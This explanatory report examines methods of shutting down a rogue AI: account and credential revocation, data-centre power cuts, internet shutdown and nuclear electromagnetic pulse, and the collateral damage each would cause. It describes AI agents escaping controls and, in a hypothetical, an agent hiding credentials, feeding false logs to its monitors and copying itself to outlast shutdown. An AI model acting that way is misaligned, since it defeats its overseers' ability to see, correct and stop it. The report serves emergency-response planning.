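# Collateral damage from shutting down AI systems, and the case for selective shutdown tools

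## What it means to shut down an AI system, and what else can be harmed

An AI shutdown is a deliberate act that stops an AI system from running, or from acting on the world, usually because its operators or a government judge it dangerous. The methods range from suspending one user's account to cutting power to a data centre. For the most extreme cases, analysts have looked at disabling the internet or detonating a nuclear weapon in space to create an electromagnetic pulse, which can wreck electronics over a wide area. "Kill switch" is the popular name for all of these. The larger ones also cause collateral damage, which is harm to people, services or equipment other than the targeted AI system.

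Shutting down AI systems became a political issue in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how OpenAI then overhauled its emergency response. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory kill switches, but Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that nobody has made clear what the switches would shut off. They would probably shut off more than one thing. The German broadcaster DW describes the mechanism in a federal bill as a number of technical processes that a company would disable or throttle, without a physical switch.

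### What has to stop

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as a file. The file does nothing on its own, but it matters to a shutdown because anyone with a copy of it can start the model again on another machine. Running the weights to produce outputs or actions is called inference. People who talk about stopping a model usually mean stopping inference by ending the processes that have the weights loaded in memory. Each of these processes is a running copy of the model. A popular model has many running copies, and one copy may be answering several users at once.

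An agent is a model inside another program, often called a harness, which carries out the model's commands, keeps notes for it and prompts it for the next step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats autonomy as a property of the model and harness together, because the same model poses different risks when it answers single prompts and when the surrounding software gives it tools, memory and the chance to keep working with less supervision. The agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords, access tokens and paid accounts that other computers accept as proof of permission. If a provider revokes them, inference may continue, but the agent can no longer get into the systems they opened.

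All this software runs on chips in servers, and the servers sit in a facility that needs electricity and a network connection. The facility need not be large. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that serving a model to users takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have trained it.

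Interrupting a lower layer stops whatever runs above it in that place, so a local shutdown is simple. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one almost impossible. Axios notes that the strongest systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived.

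Stopping the computers may also not stop the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a component from the process it is part of. Several copies of a system may be running, and other software or people may already be acting on their outputs. Switching off one copy ends the activity only if the rest of the process depends on that copy or someone can interrupt the rest too, and it does not reverse what has already happened.

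### Loss of control, coverage and selectivity

Most of this literature addresses emergencies involving loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt this wording and distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary malfunction, because in both of those cases there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

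The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on this definition. An agent that broke out of a test and lost its credentials an hour later might count under RAND's definition but would not count under the stricter one. The stricter definition also depends on the cost of recovery, and collateral damage can be a large part of that cost. A narrow tool that regained control at low cost would therefore take some incidents out of the category. Neither definition specifies when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this.

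A selective shutdown confines itself to the dangerous system, or to the part of it that is causing harm. A broad shutdown disables shared infrastructure, such as a data centre, a network or a power supply, in order to stop an AI running on it. Two ratios help to compare them. Coverage is the share of the dangerous system's running copies that a shutdown stops. Selectivity is the share of everything a shutdown stops that belonged to the dangerous system. (Statisticians call the same pair recall and precision.)

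Suppose a rogue agent is running as ten copies. Eight are in one data centre, alongside 792 jobs that belong to other customers, and two are elsewhere. Cutting the building's power stops eight of the ten copies, so coverage is 80%, but those eight are among 800 jobs stopped, so selectivity is 1%. Now suppose four of the eight copies run under a cloud account that does nothing else. Suspending the account stops those four and harms nobody, so coverage is 40% and selectivity is 100%.

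The power cut may be the more effective of the two shutdowns, but if the agent can copy itself, two survivors may be enough to rebuild the original ten. In that case, both shutdowns do little more than delay the agent. Selectivity is also limited as a measure because it counts jobs and does not account for what they are for. The 792 jobs may include a hospital's patient records and somebody's holiday photographs, and the ratio gives both the same weight.

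Responders can achieve both high coverage and high selectivity if they know exactly where the copies are. Otherwise, they can raise coverage only by stopping more things, most of them unrelated to the AI system. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that indiscriminate disruption may then be necessary, since the framework does not assume that anyone can identify the system or the infrastructure it depends on. Much of the case for broad shutdowns therefore rests on responders lacking this information.

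### The six-step ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. They put disconnection from the electrical grid last because it is "the least precise and costliest". In the terms above, it is the least selective response and causes the most collateral damage.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
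| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
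| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Firms that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges, co-location operator | Officials must reach many private parties, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

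Colgan and colleagues cite evidence of the first two failures. Testing has shown signs that agents may be able to get around monitoring, and in some cases agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

Grid disconnection becomes relevant only after the steps above it have failed, and the white paper gives four ways that could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the system is acting on its own. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree in time that anyone has lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so the white paper does not treat their occurring together as a freak coincidence. That is a lot to expect of the "moderately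 capable system" on which the paper rests its case for grid disconnection, although its own illustration requires much less.

In that illustration, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a co-location data centre, a building that houses several customers' computers. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch the agent off, so step 3 fails. Over some weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody has a complete list of its access, so step 2 fails. The agent also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. None of this takes superhuman ability. The remaining steps act on the building, which other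 customers share, or on its connections.

The scenario covers only agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere, and the paper concedes that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. Cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. Even when an agent cannot move that quickly, US law provides no swift way to cut the power.

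### Narrow and broad interventions at every level

Both software and hardware measures can be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a set of intervention levels that run from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. The owner of each level is the party with technical control over the switch, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Each level offers both narrow and broad actions. An operator can block one network address or sever the connections among many, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

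The damage from a shutdown depends on how much else uses whatever is stopped. Although disconnecting a chip is about as physical as an intervention can be, it can disrupt far fewer people than step 3 of the Brown ladder, where a developer withdraws a model that thousands of firms may be using. But the chip is a narrow target only if the dangerous copy is the only thing running on it. Even then, if that copy serves many customers, disconnecting the chip can disrupt them too.

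The right breadth also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer of a commercial model, whom a provider could stop by filtering addresses, restricting access, blocking the harness or disconnecting chips, with an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge. The escaped agent may call for several broader measures at once and more coordination among their owners. To match an incident to a response they suggest four questions:

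- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt it?
- Who owns that mechanism, and how can responders contact them?
- How will responders evaluate and verify the intervention?

Applied to the Brown illustration, these point towards the racks that the firm rents, which the co-location operator might be able to isolate without affecting the rest of the building. When the firm's logs are false, it is hard to find the source, and the logs cannot confirm that the agent has stopped. Somebody would need an independent way to check, which the responders lack.

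### Three kinds of collateral damage

The most visible damage falls on shared infrastructure. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds that an advanced AI system depends on, roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. Responses fall into three classes. Class 0 covers targeted measures up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 substantially restricts critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown, including of power, which Gruetzemacher expects would affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. The steps between the classes are probably uneven. An incident too big for one data centre is likely to involve many copies or cooperating agents, so responders would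 usually have to go from closing one site to closing a great many, rather than two or three.

A shutdown can also harm those who depend on the AI. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns organisations that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises them to plan for it. An office might lose a week of work, but the stakes are higher for a utility. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, report that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation with no fallback (a backup system that takes over when the main one stops) may have the legal right and the technical means to switch an AI off, yet depend on it too heavily to do so.

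Selectivity does not measure the harm to people who rely on the system that is shut down. If the dangerous system also balances a power grid, a shutdown that stops only that system scores 100% on selectivity and may still cause a blackout. People who rely on the system need a fallback, even when the shutdown is precise enough to protect bystanders.

Damage to infrastructure and damage to dependants can also worsen each other, because AI needs power, water, data centres and telecommunications, and the operators of those services increasingly need AI. Pendleton and colleagues describe the dependence as mutual. A power cut aimed at one AI system could therefore take down other AI systems that a utility uses to run its network, just when the utility most needs them.

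The remaining kind of damage is to relations between states. If an AI system has spread across borders, a government must either coordinate with other governments or, in Gruetzemacher's account, violate their sovereignty. The extreme case is an electromagnetic pulse, which might provoke retaliation. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, observes that the United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure, and that without credible communication beforehand this would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike.

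A shutdown that causes one of these harms may cause little of another. A developer that suspends a widely used model may halt work in thousands of offices without cutting any power lines or alarming a foreign army. Cutting the power to a co-location building where the rogue agent was the only AI would take every tenant offline, but nobody would lose an AI service they had relied on.

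## Electromagnetic pulse and internet shutdown

The broadest shutdowns that anyone has analysed in detail are in a RAND paper that Vermeer published in November 2025. It covers electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and AI tools that would hunt a rogue AI. Vermeer chose these options because each could conceivably reach the whole world, and because the United States might be able to carry them out alone and at short notice. The paper deals only with the most extreme cases, in which the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and the authorities have already concluded that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government.

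These criteria exclude most of the narrower responses from the analysis. Vermeer omits local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer also leaves out high-powered microwave weapons and strikes on power stations because they would be hard to extend to the whole world. The paper's pessimistic findings therefore apply to the blunt options that remain. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer says of a malevolent AI that has spread worldwide, "We have only bad options left to us." Vermeer considers an extinction-level catastrophe improbable but thinks lesser losses of control are likely enough to prepare for.

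### How a nuclear burst in space damages electronics

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, causing them to give off an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse does not injure people, but it makes voltage build up along any wire in its path. The voltage surges into whatever is attached to the wire, so equipment on long cables is the most exposed.

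Engineers divide the pulse into three parts. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) gives typical strengths for each. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, which US electricity companies fund. The early part, E1, rises within 2.5 billionths of a second to as much as 50,000 volts per metre at the worst-affected place on the ground, and can disrupt or burn out electronics. The intermediate part, E2, resembles a nearby lightning strike and reaches only about 100 volts per metre.

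The late part, E3, is weaker still, at tens of volts per kilometre, but it can last for minutes and power lines are very long. As Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* explains, E3 drives an almost steady current through the lines and into transformers, which work properly only on alternating current. The transformers heat up and draw extra power from the grid, and voltage may collapse across a whole region.

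Vermeer considers an attack that would rely on E1 to destroy the AI's computers. E3's effect on the grid would mainly be collateral damage, although Vermeer notes that future work might consider using it deliberately to cut off the AI's electricity.

The field outdoors is 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a centimetre of wire and may be enough to destroy small components. Walls weaken the field. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it to a tenth, equivalent to 20 decibels (dB) of shielding, while concrete and masonry reduce it less.

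CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), US government advice to the owners of essential services, gives figures that can be used to estimate roughly how a pulse would affect a computer. In the worst case, a cable inside an unshielded building picks up about 20,000 volts. If the voltage falls in proportion to the field, the cable might pick up about 4,000 volts from a less well-placed burst. Commercial equipment has to pass a test with surges of around 500 volts on its data lines, and CISA expects damage to begin at no less than twice that level.

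| Shielding from the building | Cable voltage, worst-case pulse | Cable voltage, pulse five times weaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 V | 4,000 V |
| 10 dB | 6,300 V | 1,300 V |
| 20 dB | 2,000 V | 400 V |
| 30 dB | 630 V | 130 V |

Equipment would probably survive anything below about 1,000 volts. A metal-clad building might therefore protect its computers completely from a well-placed burst a few hundred kilometres away, but fail to protect them if it were directly beneath the burst. Surge protectors on the cables would make the computers more likely to survive. An attacker would know few of these details about any particular building.

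Vermeer expects the materials and design of large computing facilities to shield their contents well. That protection would be mostly accidental, since many operators have overlooked the risk and taken no measures against it, according to Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*. Overhead power lines have no such shielding, and CISA puts the worst-case E1 voltage on them at about 300,000 volts. A pulse aimed at an AI is therefore likely to do more harm to the shared power grid than to the AI's chips.

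### Starfish Prime and the EPRI study

Vermeer sets four conditions for an electromagnetic pulse to be a viable response. One is that enough electronics under the strongest part of the pulse would fail, and Vermeer sees no practical way to test this without setting off a real pulse. The United States set one off on 8 July 1962 by exploding a 1.45-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime.

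Streetlights went out in Honolulu, more than 1,400 km away. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, Vittitoe (1989) concluded that the pulse was responsible. About 30 strings of lights failed, roughly 1% of the system's lights, though surviving repair notes list 23 strings and Power Magazine gives 36. Each string failed because of a fault in a coin-sized fuse across the transformer that fed it. The bulbs were unharmed, and each repair took about five minutes.

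The low failure rate is less reassuring than it looks. Vittitoe puts the field at Honolulu at about 5,600 volts per metre, a ninth of the worst case, and calculates that it produced voltages right at the threshold for breaking the fuses. A somewhat stronger pulse could have broken many more. Only some of the city's circuits had the vulnerable type of fuse, and Vittitoe speculates that the failure rate among the circuits at risk might have been nearer 15%. Honolulu in 1962 also had hardly any of the microelectronics that cities now depend on, so the test provides little evidence about how those would fare.

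Starfish Prime also surprised scientists by creating a new belt of radiation around the planet, held in place by the Earth's magnetic field. Satellites that flew through the belt failed, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*. Many such bursts would probably destroy a large number of satellites, including some that responders would want to use after disabling communications on the ground.

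The most thorough recent work on grid damage is a three-year study by EPRI (2019). Its researchers modelled the surges that a burst would send into substations, then tested protective relays, which disconnect a power line when something goes wrong, with simulated pulses in the laboratory. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderately powerful E1 pulse could disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines across an interconnection (one of the few very large grids that together supply the country), and a severe one about 15%. E3 could black out several states. EPRI found no support for the belief that a pulse could cause nationwide blackouts lasting years. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large power cuts, but only if utilities had first installed protection against E1.

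The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government and industry specialists, disputed almost all of this in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). EPRI had modelled only one weapon, exploding at a height that the task force said lowered the peak E1 field by about 65%. Relays in EPRI's study malfunctioned at between 15,000 and 80,000 volts, whereas a congressional commission on the threat had found upsets and damage at 3,000 to 5,000 volts. The task force also compared EPRI's scenario with the 2003 blackout, which began when overgrown trees touched power lines and left an estimated 50 million people without power. EPRI's pulse would cause relays to malfunction at thousands of points at once, yet in its model the grid lost only about 40% as much load as in 2003.

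EPRI accepts one of the criticisms, that it studied only high-voltage transmission and left out power stations and local distribution. Horton, who oversaw the research, told EPRI Journal that a pulse "would hit everything".

Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories also disagree about how much damage a pulse would do. Gibson (2024), in *EMP*, quotes the Los Alamos physicist Randy Bos, who expects that most people would only have to reboot a computer or phone. Jeffrey Carlson, an engineer who led a project on the subject at Sandia, told Sandia LabNews that even a short pulse "could take out a good portion of our electric infrastructure". According to *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024), which describes part of a model that several of the laboratories are building, the extent of the grid's vulnerability "is not well known".

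A pulse would be a poor way to stop an AI whichever side is right. If EPRI and Bos are right, most of the equipment would survive, the power would come back and the AI could resume. However, EPRI's more reassuring figures are for a single burst, and a worldwide attack would need many. According to the commission's 2017 report, which CISA quotes, an attack could threaten the survival of most of the US population. If that is right, a pulse would be far more effective against the AI, but the collateral damage could rival the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

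### The number of detonations

The field is strongest in an area beneath the burst and weakens with distance. Detonating the weapon higher spreads the pulse over more ground but lowers its peak, and beyond a certain yield a bigger weapon adds little. Vermeer estimates that a burst low enough to reach the peak field would affect more than 1 million km², but only about 100,000 km² of this, roughly the size of Iceland, would receive more than three-quarters of the peak. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations.

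Vermeer then works through what is explicitly an extreme and notional example for the whole world. The Earth has about 150 million km² of land. If a tenth of it needed a strong pulse, the attack would require

150,000,000 km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations.

The estimate of 150 detonations depends on the assumption that they must cover a tenth of the land. Covering all of it would take 1,500, while targeting only known data centres would take far fewer. The estimate also assumes that the strongly affected areas would fit together without gaps or overlaps. They would not, so covering a tenth of the land would take more than 150 detonations.

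The area at risk of collateral damage is much larger than the target area. If each burst exposes a million square kilometres to a pulse of some strength, 150 bursts expose up to 150 million, about the area of all the land on Earth. Overlaps and sea would reduce the land exposed, but an attack designed to hit a tenth of the land hard would still hit much of the rest more weakly. Exposed equipment unrelated to the AI might fail there, while copies of the AI inside buildings would probably keep running.

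Another of Vermeer's conditions is that the United States has enough suitable weapons and delivery vehicles. Vermeer assumes that it has or could acquire enough for a fairly small set of targets, such as all the data centres in one country, but thinks a global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. These could not all happen at once, because each burst ionises the atmosphere, which must recover before another pulse can form properly, and nobody knows how long that takes.

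### Effects on the human response and on other states

Even if the weapons were available and the electronics failed, the attack would have to harm the AI's ability to pursue its objectives more than people's ability to resist it. Vermeer gives the example of an AI that survives through shielded robots or restores itself from backups. The attackers would then have crippled the computers, telecommunications and power supplies they needed to keep fighting. *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure* (Luzetsky, 2025) adds water treatment and transport to the systems at risk and warns that failures in one sector can spread to others.

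A pulse seems likely to harm people more than the AI in the very cases for which Vermeer considers using one. It would badly disrupt an AI that still needed humans to run power stations and replace broken servers, but less destructive methods would also have a better chance of stopping such an AI. Vermeer's most dangerous AI can survive without human maintainers. To recover, it may need only one intact copy of its weights and enough working hardware to run them, whereas a city cannot go long without water and electricity.

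The last condition is that other nuclear powers do not retaliate. Vermeer fears that even partner countries might respond in kind to what looked like a first strike. A credible warning might prevent this, but giving one would take time, and Vermeer included the pulse because the United States might be able to use it quickly and alone. The pauses between bursts would increase the risk by giving alarmed governments more time to decide on a counterattack while the attack was still under way.

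Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially if the attack had to be global, and concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be viable.

### Why the internet is hard to shut down

An internet shutdown would try to stop a rogue AI from using the internet to copy itself onto more machines and coordinate the copies, as some scenarios assume it would. Vermeer examines three parts of the internet that a shutdown might target and finds that each has too many substitutes.

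**Routing** determines the path data takes across the internet, which consists of many separate networks belonging to telecoms companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the information on. If a network's announcements disappear, the rest of the internet can no longer reach it. This has happened by accident. A routing error caused Facebook's large outage in 2021, according to Vox.

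To produce the same effect everywhere, a government would need to simultaneously control most of the companies that run the internet's backbone. Vermeer believes most of these companies are outside the United States. Controlling only the American ones might cut the country off from the rest of the world while copies of the AI kept running inside and outside it. Networks also monitor for routing faults and may reverse them automatically, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

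**The domain name system** translates memorable names into the numerical addresses computers use. At its top are 13 root servers, which exist as nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Only 12 organisations operate them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Having so few operators makes a shutdown more manageable in theory, and Vermeer calls it potentially the more tractable approach.

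But many other computers keep copies of the information, so names would keep working for a while. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. By then an AI could have stored the addresses it needed and could reach those machines without using names. Most people could not do this, so the shutdown might stop billions of them from using the internet while barely affecting the AI.

**Exchange points** are buildings where networks connect to one another. Together with undersea cables, they are the closest thing the internet has to physical chokepoints, and a small number of them carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. But there are well over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Traffic can also travel by satellite, over connections within each country, and over large companies' private links, which bypass the exchanges. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting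 the exchanges would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Concentrating on the busiest ones could disrupt most traffic, but the rest would find other paths, so the internet would probably slow down rather than stop. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible on any timescale that would help against a rogue AI.

Slowing the internet could still help contain an AI. Suppose its weights take up one terabyte. Copying them to another machine takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. A short text message with instructions for another copy would arrive almost at once at either speed. Losing the fastest routes would therefore slow the AI's spread much more than it would hinder coordination among existing copies.

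### Containment without removal

None of these measures would stop a copy that is already running, so coverage could be close to zero even if the entire internet were shut down. The copies would be isolated from each other, but each could keep doing whatever its own machine or local network allowed. Vermeer argues that all three approaches would hinder or contain the AI, and that somebody would still have to remove it by other means.

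The people removing the AI copies would need to find infected machines, distribute software to clean them and compare results across many countries, all without the internet. If they restored connections before they had finished, any surviving copy could spread again. The shutdown would therefore have to last until they had found every copy or judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The length of the shutdown would largely determine its cost. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military operations among the functions that depend on the internet, and predicts massive economic harm but gives no figure. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, or about $300 billion a day. If a shutdown halted a tenth of that output, a share assumed only for illustration, the loss would be around $30 billion a day, or close to $1 trillion a month. This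 estimate leaves out deaths, injuries and lasting damage.

Multiplying the loss from a one-day national shutdown by the number of countries and days would probably underestimate the cost of a global shutdown, even after adjusting for the size of each economy. When one government cuts off its own country, foreign banks, suppliers and cloud services keep working, and some firms can move their business abroad. In a global shutdown, firms would have nowhere to go. A shutdown twice as long would probably also cost more than twice as much. A shop that cannot take card payments for an afternoon loses some sales, but if payments, deliveries and fuel orders all fail for two weeks, it may have nothing left to sell.

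### Less damaging options when the targets are known

Vermeer thinks other options would probably be better than a pulse when responders can identify specific targets and do not need a worldwide effect. The paper's example is cutting power to a cluster of data centres or to a region. Neither would involve nuclear weapons, and if the grid operator cuts the power in an orderly way, it can restore supply afterwards without replacing burnt-out equipment across a continent.

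Planning could make such options available in more cases. Vermeer considered only what the United States could do alone at short notice, and points out that governments that had coordinated before a crisis would have more choices. Each could respond locally, regionally or nationally on its own territory. A government that cut power to a data centre within its own borders would not violate another country's sovereignty, and nobody would mistake the power cut for a nuclear attack.

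## Cutting electricity to data centres

Colgan and colleagues, who have studied cutting the power to data centres in the United States, consider it a weak backstop at best, even within a country's own borders. They consider its use in emergencies of middling severity, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that someone can identify. In a milder incident, the system's developer or cloud provider could probably stop it. In a threat to civilisation, officials might disregard the legal and organisational obstacles to cutting the power.

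The example of the cyber agent on rented space falls in the middle range. Once inside its victims' systems, the agent starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Officials would want to stop it within hours, but the threat would hardly justify ignoring the courts.

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes for an order to cut the power, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Location matters because a utility disconnects premises, so it needs an address. In the illustration, investigators would use the firm's billing account to find the racks it rents. But the agent also has access to a few hundred other organisations, and investigators could not tell from the bill whether it had started copies on those organisations' machines.

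### Who can order the cut

Utilities already have the switches to cut off customers, and during severe shortages grid operators tell them to disconnect some to keep the rest of the system working. Utilities have no comparable procedure for a customer whose computers are dangerous. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (Colgan et al., Heatmap, 2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that their drafters did not foresee computers in one building harming people thousands of miles away. It concludes that if it became necessary to disconnect a data centre tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

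The main federal emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is meant to keep electricity flowing. It allows the Energy Department to order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission facilities during a war or emergency, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. The department has mostly used it to let power stations run at full output during heat waves and cold snaps. By July 2026, Spotlight PA (2026) reported, the department was also using it to let grid operators direct large users, including data centres, to switch to their own generators. This may be the closest thing the United States has to a federal order to cut off a data centre's electricity, but the computers keep running on the generators.

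The department reads the section broadly. In an order concerning the Campbell power plant in Michigan, it declared an emergency even though state and federal regulators had determined that the grid did not need the plant. A determined administration might claim that the same section lets it order a disconnection, and defend the order in court afterwards. The utility would have to decide immediately whether to obey.

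Other measures come closer to an off switch, but they too are meant for shortages, so an official would have no grounds to use them against an AI when power was plentiful. Texas passed a law in June 2025 requiring regulators to set standards for disconnecting large users in grid emergencies, according to Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers*. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed that new data centres might not be guaranteed power in an emergency. KSL NewsRadio's *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy* reports that many people doubted PJM's authority to enforce this. In October 2026, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden during shortages, according to Kyrylenko's (2026) *Federal Regulators Block Data-center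 Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.

If the companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route. Heatmap notes that a court order might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The legal gap matters much less when the companies cooperate, and many probably would if federal investigators phoned to say that a tenant was attacking hospitals. But the data-centre operator would have to believe the caller, and might worry that the tenant would sue.

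Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computer systems a utility uses to cut power, so even a valid order could fail. In their illustration, the agent has already broken into utilities. Crews can usually open the switches by hand, but they have to drive to the site first.

### What happens after the switch opens

When the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly. They usually last a few minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators then run until they break down or run out of fuel. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries.

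A generator burns roughly 270 litres of diesel for each megawatt-hour of electricity, so a 25-megawatt (MW) site would need about 160,000 litres a day, or around five large road tankers. Blocking the tankers would eventually stop the site. To stop it sooner, somebody would have to switch off the generators and batteries on site, either with the operator's cooperation or by forcing entry. An operator who cooperates can disconnect the computers without a grid cut, and if the operator refuses, the cut achieves little until the fuel runs out.

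Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, has had three events of this kind, in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. Each time, a fault on a high-voltage line made the voltage dip, and the data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power.

In the 2024 event, which involved about 1,500 MW, the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of the data centres, according to Power Magazine. The line had six faults, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Most of the load, about 1,260 MW, disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed off the grid for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* explains that after several faults in quick succession, many backup systems do not return to grid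 power until someone switches them back manually.

These events are good evidence that data centres can run without the grid for hours, but they do not show how long the fuel would last, because grid power was available again almost at once and the customers returned to it when they were ready.

During a day on generators, an agent that can copy itself could send out more than 100 one-terabyte copies of its weights over a 10-gigabit connection. The power cut might also prompt it to start copying itself, since data centres have monitoring systems that record the loss of grid supply, and an agent might be able to read them. Responders would therefore need to disconnect the agent from the network before or when they cut the power.

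Once the backup generators and batteries stop, inference ends and the running copies of the agent disappear from memory, but the weights remain on the site's storage drives. Many servers restart their software automatically when power returns, which could bring the agent back. Responders would have to find and isolate the drives holding the weights before restoring power, and the site's other tenants would have to wait until then.

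A grid cut would not affect some planned data centres. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with an announced capacity of about 10,600 MW, that would rely mainly on power generated on site. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) notes that Amazon is developing a 7,600 MW gas-powered campus in West Texas with no grid connection, and Microsoft one of about 2,000 MW nearby. These projects may not all go ahead. New Mexico's top land official has already rejected a gas pipeline for one large project.

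To stop an off-grid campus, officials would have to shut down its generators or cut off its gas supply. Closing a pipeline that serves only the campus could be quite selective, because no homes would lose gas. But officials would need legal authority over the gas supply, and the campus might be able to keep running on batteries or stored fuel.

### Damage to other tenants

Backup power in a co-location building keeps everyone's equipment running, including the machines the AI agent runs on. When it stops, everyone whose equipment shares the same electrical supply loses service at the same time.

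The damage depends largely on how much warning the tenants get. A sudden loss of power wipes anything held in memory, so a calculation that last saved its progress six hours ago loses six hours of work. Databases may need repairs if the power fails while they are recording a change, and ageing drives sometimes fail to restart. Large companies can often switch to a second copy of their services in another city. A clinic that rents a single rack may have no such copy, and its staff might have to work on paper until the data centre reopens.

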